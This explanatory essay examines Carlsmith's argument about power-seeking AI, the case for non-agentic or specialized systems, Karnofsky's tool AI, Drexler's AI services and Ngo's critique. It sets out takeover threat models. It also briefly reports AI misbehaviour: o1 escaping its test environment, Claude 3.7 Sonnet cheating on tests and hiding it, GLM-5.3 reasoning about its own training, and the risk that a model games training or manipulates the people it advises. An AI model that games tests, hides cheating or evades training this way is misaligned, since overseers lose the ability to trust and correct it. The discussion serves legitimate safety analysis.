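# Specialized non-agentic AI as an alternative to general AI agents: Carlsmith's argument and its critics

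## Carlsmith's question and the kinds of AI system it distinguishes

A translation program that uses artificial intelligence (AI) only turns one text into another. An agent, in the sense common in AI research, pursues a goal by predicting where different actions would lead and choosing those that bring the goal closer. Worries about people losing control of AI centre on agents, since a capable agent with a badly chosen goal might gather resources its makers never meant it to have, or resist being switched off. If systems that do not plan strategically can do the work people want done, how strong is the reason to build systems that do?

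The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith addressed this question as part of a larger argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. According to Forethought's profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude. He takes the non-strategic alternative seriously as a possibility but bets against it.

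### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith's argument is about existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Each premise assumes the ones before it, and Carlsmith gives each one a credence, or subjective probability. The short names below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument.

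1. Possibility (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, plan towards objectives and understand what power would bring them.
2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy.
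4. Power-seeking (65%): some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment (40%): the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that loss is an existential catastrophe.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith asks readers to treat the number as tentative. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

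The question about non-strategic systems belongs to the incentives premise. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. In his sense, if people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. So the premise can be true even if nobody wants a strategic planner for its own sake. He gives the premise 80%, mainly because he expects planning and an understanding of power to help with many valuable tasks. He writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if this expectation proved wrong.

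If someone gives the incentives premise a probability of 20% and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the product of all the premises' probabilities falls to a quarter of its former size, about 1.3%.

Leaving the other estimates unchanged is a simplification, though, because whatever persuaded a person that the incentives are weak would probably change those estimates too. Carlsmith's own figures show one such link. In a shorter version of the argument, he drops the incentives premise and lowers his credence in alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%, because fewer flawed systems would look worth deploying without strong incentives. Taken with his other numbers, the 35% implies a credence of only about 15% in alignment difficulty where strong incentives are absent (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35). On the other hand, the 1.3% omits every catastrophe that happens without strong incentives.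 Somebody might build a dangerous planner out of scientific curiosity, or a system that doesn't meet one of the conditions might still seek power. Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for this reason.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not give new credences for the separate premises, so the 1.3%, which is based on his 2021 numbers, has no updated version.

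### Advanced, planning, strategically aware

Carlsmith gives the systems he worries about the name APS systems, after three properties.

In Carlsmith's terms, a system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done at a high level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, but it should come close to automating the tasks fully. This standard is lower than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, because a system can meet it in one field and be useless in others.

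Agentic planning means using models of the world to make plans that serve an objective, and then carrying out those plans. A clear example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Carlsmith doesn't require the system to use any particular algorithm, but its internal processing must be similar enough to this kind of planning that an observer could predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way.

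A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. A rough test is whether it could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use that knowledge when it plans.

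Planning and awareness are central to the argument because the reason to expect power-seeking is that power is useful for other ends. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective. This can influence what a system does only if the system pursues an objective by weighing consequences and recognises how power would help. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a program that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the program doesn't break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist the engineers who come to take it offline, so the harm is limited to what it can do with the power it already has.

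The argument applies to systems with the two properties, but that does not make it sound. Thorstad grants that power would serve many goals but denies that this shows agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith concedes part of the point, saying that he had left the instrumental argument too vague and that one has to consider all of an AI's options and motives together. Thorstad's objection bears on the premise about alignment difficulty and the premises after it. It does not affect the incentives premise, though whether that premise is true matters less if he is right.

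A system can also count as an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense without having an explicit utility function (a formula that scores every outcome) or long-term goals. It may plan only when given a task and have no aims in between. It can be made up of many parts that do not plan individually, and it may qualify even if it can only answer questions and cannot act directly in the world. Several proposals for safer AI work by removing a feature that these definitions do not require, so that change alone does not take a system out of the worrying class.

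### Three distinctions, often run together

The choice often described as one between narrow tools and general agents involves three separate distinctions. A system may be narrow or general in the range of tasks it can do. It may or may not plan. If it plans, the models it plans with may or may not represent power over people and the world. Most combinations are possible.

| Range | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | Example |
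|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | No | No | A program that classifies proteins |
| Narrow | Yes | No | A program that plays Go |
| Narrow | Yes | Yes | A hacking system that works out what control of more computers would let it do |
| General | No | No | A text predictor with broad knowledge and no aims |
| General | Yes | Yes | An automated chief executive |

The hacking system is an example of a narrow system that could be dangerous. If it beats the best human hackers, it is an APS system even if it is poor at everything else, and Carlsmith notes that a program skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely. He still thinks specialization lowers the danger. A strategically aware system that excels at one kind of medical research but cannot hack, invest or persuade seems to him much less threatening than a versatile one, and about as useful for curing cancer.

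The text predictor is the opposite case. It may contain as much information about politics, money and weapons as any planner, but it lacks strategic awareness on Carlsmith's definition, which requires the information to shape plans. Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a general system that explains and predicts but has no goals, is intended to occupy the same place in the table. Building non-agentic AI and building narrow AI are therefore separate proposals, and evidence that general systems outcompete specialized ones does not by itself show that agents outcompete non-agents.

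### The definitions on real systems

Carlsmith does not count a thermostat as agentic, although it can look purposeful because it keeps a room near a chosen temperature. Like a forest fire or a ball rolling downhill, it does nothing close to planning with a model of the world.

AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, plans by looking ahead through possible moves and choosing among them by their prospects of winning. Its successor MuZero first learns a model of the game it is playing, whether chess, Go, shogi or an Atari video game, and then plans with that model. Both are agentic planners on Carlsmith's account, but neither comes near strategic awareness, because their models cover only the game. He reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion about self-driving cars. As he understood them in 2021, they planned by combining long-range route-finding with short-term predictions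 of traffic, but neither part could represent what it would mean for the car to gain power over anyone.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is harder to classify. OpenAI trained it to predict text, but a system trained that way might do something like planning internally as it produces its output. Carlsmith argues that the output may not reveal whether it does.

This matters most when the output is itself a plan. If a user asks such a model for an excellent business plan and gets one, Carlsmith does not count this as agentic planning, since the model is not producing the text to promote some objective of its own. In his 2025 essay, he makes the same point about later language models. One of them may write a decent business plan without predicting the text's consequences and preferring them to others, so being able to plan does not mean that planning drives the model's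 behaviour. But the classification can change once someone connects the model to software that carries out the plan, checks the results and prompts it for the next step, because the combined system both makes plans and executes them.

Developers have since built many systems of roughly this form. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a language agent as a language model inside a larger architecture that lets the whole system plan for the long term. Its main example is a set of simulated characters in a virtual town, who decide what to do by repeatedly observing, reflecting and planning. In 2021 Carlsmith wrote that current AI systems did not plan, lacked strategic awareness, or both. By 2025 he judged that existing agents already met several of the conditions for dangerous agency, "at least in weak forms". In his view, they can plan, planning drives what they do, they stick to a plan well enough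 to carry it out, and they care to some degree about outcomes. He found it harder to tell whether the plans they consider include defying their overseers, and whether their time horizons are long enough for large-scale power-seeking to be worthwhile.

So a present-day language agent meets the planning condition, at least weakly. Strategic awareness is less settled. Carlsmith had observed in 2021 that training on internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation, so the agent probably has the knowledge, but it is unclear how far that knowledge guides its plans. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, says it is still debated whether language models have world models at all, and finds little evidence so far on how memory, tools and action affect the answer. That debate concerns what the models represent internally. Carlsmith's standard is looser, because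 an agent that behaves as if it planned with such a model would satisfy it. Whether language agents meet the advanced capabilities condition varies from agent to agent, and depends on whether the agent can do a power-conferring task nearly unaided.

### Tool AI

An older proposal distinguishes AI systems by whether the system or its user acts. The charity evaluator GiveWell had considered recommending the Singularity Institute, a charity devoted to AI risk. In 2012 GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in how the program works would lead it to trick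 the user into accepting.

According to Karnofsky, agents and tool AI differ in one step. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, whereas tool AI shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. He argued that because the calculation is the same, even a very general AI could run in "tool mode". If it needed more data, it could report this and let people decide whether to collect them.

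The proposal depends on programmers being able to separate calculating from executing. Karnofsky thought they could do this in nearly all the software at the time. Large neural networks make this less clear, because developers do not write the steps; they search for a network that performs well, and often understand little of how it works. They can still give a finished model no means of acting, but they cannot easily establish whether it plans while it works out what to display.

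Karnofsky's line differs from Carlsmith's here. Google Maps falls on the safe side of both, although similar route-finding inside a self-driving car is part of an agentic planner. A system that only answers questions, but chooses its answers for their effect on the reader, would have the interface of a tool and still be a planner in Carlsmith's sense. Karnofsky did not count such a system as a tool either, because he distinguished tool AI from an "oracle", an agent confined to answering questions. A user who sees only the answers may be unable to tell whether a tool or an oracle produced them.

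## Do valuable tasks need strategic planning? Carlsmith's arguments on both sides

Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate tasks such as research, engineering and business strategy. The incentives premise concerns whether they will need APS systems, which combine advanced capabilities with agentic planning and strategic awareness, or can use systems that lack planning or awareness. Carlsmith gives five reasons why an automated economy might run mostly on non-APS systems, drawing heavily on an unpublished document by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher.

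### Reasons to think people could do without APS systems

Many useful tasks don't seem to require planning or an understanding of power. Carlsmith's examples include translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond. He limits the claim to current levels of performance, because a system that developers push much further might start doing the same task in a different way. Still, most of the work in automating research or engineering might not require planning or an understanding of power either.

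AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Determining a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of the program's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold does this task without carrying out a plan, and a model of human politics would not help it. But it automates only one step of research. Scientists still decide which proteins to study and how to use the predictions, whereas Carlsmith's standard for advanced capabilities is close to full automation of a task like scientific research.

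The remaining steps may be harder to do without planning, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Suppose developers train a model to minimise its average error over the positions of all the atoms in an enzyme. Most of those atoms are in the middle of the molecule, but an engineer who wants the enzyme to do a particular job cares about the few at the binding site. Soares concludes that a system that can design something that works must somehow focus on the questions that affect the result, which he counts as planning in pursuit of an objective.

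Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that valuable tasks need strategic planning, but he doubts that all such planning would lead to power-seeking. Squirrels, for example, bury nuts for the winter but do not take whatever other steps might help them survive it. He calls behaviour like this "sphexish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. He finds it easiest to picture a future without APS systems as one full of sphexish machines, whose planning is too brittle or too confined to one domain to extend to seeking power. Soares agrees that a sphexish way to design advanced nanotechnology would be extremely valuable, but does not expect one to exist. AlphaFold does not settle the disagreement, because it predicts protein structures but does not design them.

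Carlsmith's next reason is that specialization is often useful, as it is among factory workers, and a highly specialized system may have less need to plan or to understand its wider situation. What many such systems might do in combination is a separate question. Self-driving cars are a useful test because, on his account, they plan but lack strategic awareness. In an analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

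Waymo did the analysis itself, although it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data. The human benchmark excludes freeways, the cities have little snow, and Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Waymo also raises the human benchmark to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report to the police, a share that may vary by city.

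The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research organisation, reached a similar result with less data. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

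So a narrow planner can do a difficult job among unpredictable people more safely than they do. This supports the view that strategic awareness is often unnecessary, but not the view that planning is unnecessary. Driving also doesn't confer significant power, and Waymo has had hundreds of millions of miles to find and correct mistakes. Crash statistics don't show how the software plans. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that he understood these cars to lack strategic awareness, but said he had not investigated this.

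Carlsmith also pointed out that the AI systems of 2021 were not APS systems. This partly reflected what developers could build, but it might also have indicated which systems would matter most economically. That evidence now looks weak, because developers built agents once they could. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai subtitled its technical report *GLM-5* (2026) "from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering", and designed the model's training to help it learn from long, varied sequences of actions.

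The dangers of APS systems might push developers towards other kinds of system, though Carlsmith notes that some developers will be less cautious than others. So far, developers have often responded to risk by building a capable system and restricting access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) of its model GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* put the expected delay at only about two weeks. Both companies were worried mainly about misuse by people, and a scare about power-seeking might have a stronger effect.

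Carlsmith's last reason is moral. Some developers might avoid building an AI system that plans and has strategic awareness, because these properties may be among those that would make the system's own interests matter, or may tend to accompany them. This is a weak basis for a forecast, and Carlsmith himself says that people could ignore such concerns on a wide scale.

Even if people build APS systems, Carlsmith expects many kinds of non-APS systems to exist alongside them, some with large effects of their own and some that help manage the risk.

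### Usefulness

Carlsmith thinks the strongest reason to expect APS systems is that they would be useful. Planning is a powerful way to achieve a specific result, especially in a complex and unfamiliar setting that allows little trial and error. For example, a company entering a new market has to predict what different choices would lead to and pick one, because it can't enter the market repeatedly and keep the best attempt. Carlsmith sees the same kind of planning in running experiments and pursuing political or military goals, and in many of the smaller tasks these involve, such as gathering information, dealing with stakeholders and allocating resources.

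Strategic awareness is useful for related reasons. A system that manages a business or a campaign has to understand its situation, deal with other agents and recognise its options, some of which involve power. Customers who want help with strategy have a reason to pay for a system that models these things.

The argument extends to systems that only give advice. A sufficiently sophisticated predictor might do better if it planned how to process its inputs, what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. If so, there would still be demand for planning even if people made all the decisions, because some of the planning would happen before the system gave an answer. But a system can plan where to look for data without considering power, so the argument supports planning in predictors more strongly than strategic awareness.

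The best available measure of how useful AI agents have become is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests them on real freelance projects. It includes 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the original brief and files, and three human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The best of six agents succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many of the agents' failures were mundane, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and the agents often could not check and repair their work.

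Those results date from October 2025. When evaluators compared the agents' work directly, newer models generally ranked above older ones. An agent that could deliver a large share of such projects unaided would be worth a lot of money, which is the kind of incentive to build agents that Carlsmith had in mind. But all six systems in the index were agents, and nobody gave the same projects to a freelancer working with a non-agentic model that drafted, predicted and suggested, so the results don't show how much of the value depends on the system planning and acting by itself.

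They are even less informative about strategic awareness. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interacting with a client or working in a team, where understanding other people's aims and influence would matter most. A freelancer who receives a complete brief for a logo or a floor plan has little need to reason about power. Of the few successes in 2025, many were also jobs whose output resembles that of a single tool, such as separating vocals from a recording or generating an advertisement.

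### One general system may be the cheapest

Planners might end up doing even tasks that don't require planning. Carlsmith suspects that most useful tasks have too little data to train a separate system for each. Developers might do better to train one system that can learn new tasks from very few examples, and the best way to build it might be to train a planner with a broad understanding of how the world works, then adapt it to each task.

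This counts as an incentive only in Carlsmith's broad sense, as with the flammable tables. A firm might want a translator and a bookkeeping program but not a strategist. If a general agent that does both jobs costs less than two specialized programs, the firm's money still goes towards building general agents.

Mathematics has moved quickly in this direction. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system specialized in writing formal proofs, worked with a geometry program to solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six, working in ordinary language. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its latest general model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during pre-release testing. The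 model had also designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics.

Here general systems overtook a specialized one in its own domain, which supports Carlsmith's point about cost and data but doesn't show that strategic awareness was needed. AlphaProof's training used the method of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Carlsmith already counts as an agentic planner, so the shift to general systems added breadth rather than planning. Knowing what would happen if someone switched the computer off doesn't help to prove a theorem. Mathematics also allows almost unlimited trial and error, since a computer can check each formal proof, whereas Carlsmith's case for planning is strongest where mistakes do serious harm and there are few chances to try. The general models probably did learn about their strategic situation from their training text, but as a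 side effect of how developers make them.

### Planning that nobody asked for

Carlsmith's remaining reason is that planning and strategic awareness might develop without anyone intending it, or be hard to prevent. For example, GPT-3 might have planned internally while predicting text. A system might also infer something strategically important from information that looked harmless, and a collection of simple systems might interact in ways that amount to agency.

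Carlsmith argues that the more useful planning is as a kind of thinking, the more often heavy optimization should produce it, whether or not anyone wants it. So evidence that a task can be done well without planning weakens both arguments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares put the byproduct argument more strongly. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they write that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. They mention OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, hid the cheating. Developers clearly did not want this behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that planning develops without developers aiming for it, because AI companies are trying to build agents, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves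 stress. Some of the cheating also required no long-range plan, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet often just returned the values that a test expected.

A finding from the safety organisation Apollo Research comes closer to strategic awareness. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about its own training during standard tests. For instance, it considered that a bad action taken now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it factored this into its decisions. The researchers noticed this reasoning while reading transcripts. They had not tried to elicit it, and it occurred in settings that mentioned neither training nor future models.

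In these episodes, the model's knowledge of its situation seems to have influenced its choices. Carlsmith's definition requires this influence, which is usually hard to establish for language models. The model reasoned this way only occasionally, though, and it was protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals.

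Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's attention to its own training grew out of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, as the model learned to seek reward and to think about how its environment would score it. OpenAI has described elaborate reasoning about tests and training in one of its own models by the end of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 not only to predict text but also to attempt tasks in a large range of simulated workspaces, so planning was part of the aim and only the attention to its own training was a surprise. The finding suggests that developers who set out to build planners may get some strategic awareness as well, but it is not evidence that a system built only to predict will become a planner.

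Carlsmith is cautious about all such arguments because people often reason that an AI system will need whatever capability humans use to do a task, and his impression is that claims of this form have a poor record. In 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that did complex programming or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. He also cites driving, which one might have expected to require a broad understanding of what is going on. The safety figures for Waymo's cars have since made that example stronger. His caution applies most directly to claims about what future tasks will need. It has less force against Apollo's finding, because Apollo observed such reasoning in a trained model, whether or not the model's tasks required it.

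### The 80% and other people's estimates

Carlsmith places the most weight on usefulness, so learning that APS systems are not uniquely useful would reassure him, even though developers might still build them because general training is cheap, or they might emerge as unplanned byproducts. His 80% estimate leaves a 20% chance that strong incentives to build APS systems never appear, if such systems are possible and affordable.

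Others mostly gave similar or higher figures. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, to review his argument. Their median for the incentives premise was 90%. Open Philanthropy had also sought reviews from academics and AI researchers, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Eleven of the twelve reviewers in his summary table gave a figure for the premise, and their median was 80%, the same as Carlsmith's. They differed widely, however, in their overall estimates of catastrophe by 2070.

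| Credence in the incentives premise | Number of reviewers | Their overall estimates of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 30%, 65% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 3.5% |
| 65% | 1 | 12% |
| 50% | 3 | under 0.001%, 2%, 9% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.00002% |

Garfinkel, whose list informed the five reasons for doubt, is one of the four reviewers who gave 80%. Soares, the twelfth reviewer, used a shorter version of the argument without a separate premise about incentives.

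Disagreement about the premise explains little of the spread in the overall estimates. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that incentives would be strong, but their overall estimate was 1%, compared with his original 5%, partly because they gave the disempowerment premise 5% and he gave it 40%. Thorstad, who gave the 20% estimate, asked for more clarity about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness the argument requires. He gave alignment difficulty 0.1%, so replacing his 20% with Carlsmith's 80% would raise his overall estimate only to about 0.0001%.

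## Drexler's AI services: general capability from specialized parts

An AI may not need to plan strategically to predict a protein's shape, but much of the demand for AI will be for large jobs that combine hundreds of smaller tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could combine specialized systems to do those jobs too. He calls his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He was responding to a picture then common in AI safety, of a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) that pursues its own goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable.

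### How the model works

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A service typically delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, receives a text, returns it in another language and is then finished. Knowledge of psychology, history or geophysics might improve the translation, and Drexler sets no limit on how much of it the system could have, but the system would use it only to translate. A service can therefore draw on broad knowledge to perform a narrow task. Some services, such as self-driving cars, are agents.

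New services come from automated research. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, since people do those tasks now. By 2019 programs were already searching for better network designs and training settings, although people still had to define what to search. As programs take over more of this work, research speeds up and produces better research tools. No system has to modify itself for this to happen.

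Someone who wanted a new service would describe it to a set of development services. These would interpret the request, ask questions, propose and test designs, and later monitor and upgrade the finished service. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A pool of services that can build a system for any task has this ability, even if no single service in the pool can do everything.

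Drexler keeps the development process separate from its products. A translation system doesn't need the machinery for building AI systems, and if the released version stays fixed, testers can examine exactly what customers will use. Learning happens centrally. If N cars pool their driving experience, they collect a given amount in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/N. He points out that skill and learning are separable even in people, since an expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert.

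### Dividing up an engineering design

Engineering design is a demanding test for the model, because a good design system would have to model the world, make plans and communicate with people. In the scenarios that worried AI safety researchers, the dangerous AI does the same things. Suppose a client wants a small cargo aircraft. In Drexler's scheme the work would go roughly like this:

1. A conversational system turns the client's words, sketches and references to earlier aircraft into an informal description.
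2. Another system translates the description into technical specifications, and the client helps refine the objectives and constraints.
3. The core of the process generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the specifications and repeats.
4. A shared library stores designs so that later projects can build on them.
5. Further systems screen the result and compare it with competing designs before anyone builds it. Experience with the finished aircraft then informs later work.

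Development services build and upgrade all these systems. Drexler expects real systems to be even more specialized, since designing a computer chip takes different methods from designing a wing. He notes that human engineers already organise their work in much the same way. An AGI agent that could design aircraft would need the same functions, so hiding them inside one system would not simplify the problem. In his scheme, no component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world. Consulting the client is part of the work rather than a delay, because that is how the system finds out what to design.

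On Carlsmith's definitions, though, the core might still count as an agentic planner, because it predicts how each option would turn out and picks the best, much as AlphaGo does. But it lacks strategic awareness, because its models cover airframes and engines, not power over people.

### "AGI agents offer no compelling value"

Drexler devotes a chapter to incentives, starting from the premise that people value AI systems for what they do, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent. Scientific curiosity may lead someone to build an AGI agent for its own sake, but economic and military competition rewards results.

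Drexler observes that different jobs need different competencies and none needs all of them. To meet every new demand, people need a way to develop AI systems with new competencies. That development consists of engineering tasks, such as specification, testing and upgrading, which AI services can perform. An AGI agent would have to contain the same functions, so combining them in one opaque, self-modifying system would add difficulty and risk without saving work. With separate components, developers can also test each part, compare rival versions and use one system to look for faults in another. He concludes that there is little practical reason to build such an agent.

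Drexler's argument depends heavily on defining "comprehensive" so broadly that services can do anything an AGI agent could, including coordinating other services behind a single interface. This definition settles what a set of services could do in principle, but not whether it would work as well or as cheaply as an integrated agent.

A related worry is that competition will push people out of the process. Drexler replies that basic AI research produces algorithms and training methods, which don't affect the world until someone applies them. People can set the goals of this research and monitor it from outside without approving each step, so oversight doesn't have to slow it down. He accepts that applications affect the world directly and often need people to take part, so his argument doesn't cover the business and political work where Carlsmith expects strategic planners to be most useful.

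Drexler also doubts that competition will force leaders to hand over strategic decisions. He expects AI systems to take control where people are too slow, as in missile defence or high-speed trading, but strategy usually allows more time. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for very fast strikes. An AI system that could make excellent decisions could also offer excellent options, so a leader would lose little by choosing among them.

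This assumes that the system gives honest advice. If developers train an adviser to bring about good results, its score is roughly the probability that the client accepts the advice multiplied by the value of the result if the client does. The adviser can then raise its score by being more persuasive. Drexler proposes scoring advice only by the value of the result if the client accepts it, so that manipulating the client into accepting doesn't raise the score. But he concedes that where advisers compete for customers, the most popular may be the most seductive.

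His last argument is that strong optimization narrows a system to its task. Optimizing a car for racing makes it useless for carrying passengers. Similarly, if the training objective penalizes an AI system for the computation it uses, more optimization removes more of the skills and plans unrelated to its task. Well-optimized components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument requires an objective with limits in time and scope, and a real penalty for wasted resources. It hardly applies to a system that developers optimize to make as much money as possible.

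### What Drexler concedes

Drexler acknowledges that services can be dangerous. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that services may interact in ways that produce agent-like behaviour nobody designed. People could use services to do deliberate harm, or to build products that are addictive and bad for their users. They could also use them to build AGI agents, since a comprehensive set of services includes building agents. He thinks AGI will probably be built unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many people want to create it. He hopes powerful services will exist first and help people understand and contain the agents that follow.

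Drexler argues that AGI agents have little practical value, but he does not predict that nobody will build them. If he is right, there would likely be less pressure to build them, and they would appear under different conditions.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals. An APS system (one with advanced capabilities that plans with strategic awareness) need not do either. It could have fixed weights, work on one assignment at a time, and stop when it finishes. Drexler expects some services to be stable, task-focused agents, and one that ran political campaigns well might meet Carlsmith's definition. So the incentives premise could be true even if Drexler is right about AGI agents.

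Carlsmith's other reply is that systems that are not APS systems can combine to form one. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another generates plans that the first would rate highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems. None of the four is trying to raise earnings within the law, but the combination is, because the company designed it to.

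Drexler argues that a system of services need not behave like one agent maximizing a single utility function, since its parts may compete or criticize each other. That doesn't answer this example, because Carlsmith's definition of planning does not require a utility function. Carlsmith acknowledges that the modular design has an advantage, which is that people can take over some of the parts, such as judging whether a plan is ethical. Their judgements are a useful check only if they constrain what the whole system does, and only while the company is willing to wait for them.

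### What specialization gains and costs

Whether companies would choose specialized parts depends partly on engineering trade-offs. A specialized device can be much better at its one function. Carlsmith borrows Garfinkel's example of a phone, whose camera and flashlight are worse than the best separate ones. Human economies reward the division of labour for similar reasons. Narrow systems may also be easier to keep safe, because they can do less if something goes wrong.

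People still carry a phone instead of several specialized devices, and Carlsmith lists several reasons why general AI systems may win out in the same way. Making and storing many separate systems can cost more than one general system. Specialized systems may adapt badly when the task changes, as when a factory needs new robots every time it redesigns its product. They can also be harder to coordinate, just as three assistants who separately handle email, scheduling and travel must keep each other informed, which makes them less convenient than one who does all three. And if developers do coordinate a set of specialized systems well, the set may act as a general agent.

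Making an APS system specialized does not remove the danger either. Besides the hacking system that copies itself, Carlsmith's examples include one that designs a new virus, one that controls automated weapons, and one that manipulates enough voters to change the result of an election.

### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), accepts much of Drexler's forecast. He thinks AI services may well replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he objects that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

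Ngo supports the second half with the example of his own essay. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on broad background knowledge. He doesn't see how separate services would divide that work. An AI system might still have modules inside it, but Ngo expects modules that develop through training to outperform ones whose roles people have specified or can even understand. And if many services need the same abilities, merging the services would be more efficient.

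The combined services would also need something to coordinate them, and Ngo imagines an overseer service that assigns work to the others. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world to handle unfamiliar jobs, and it would have to operate for long periods to carry out complex plans. It would then lack the limits that make the other services seem safe, and if it had goals, it could use all the others to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. In that case, the disagreement is about how well a divided overseer would perform, which is largely an empirical question.

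### Foundation models

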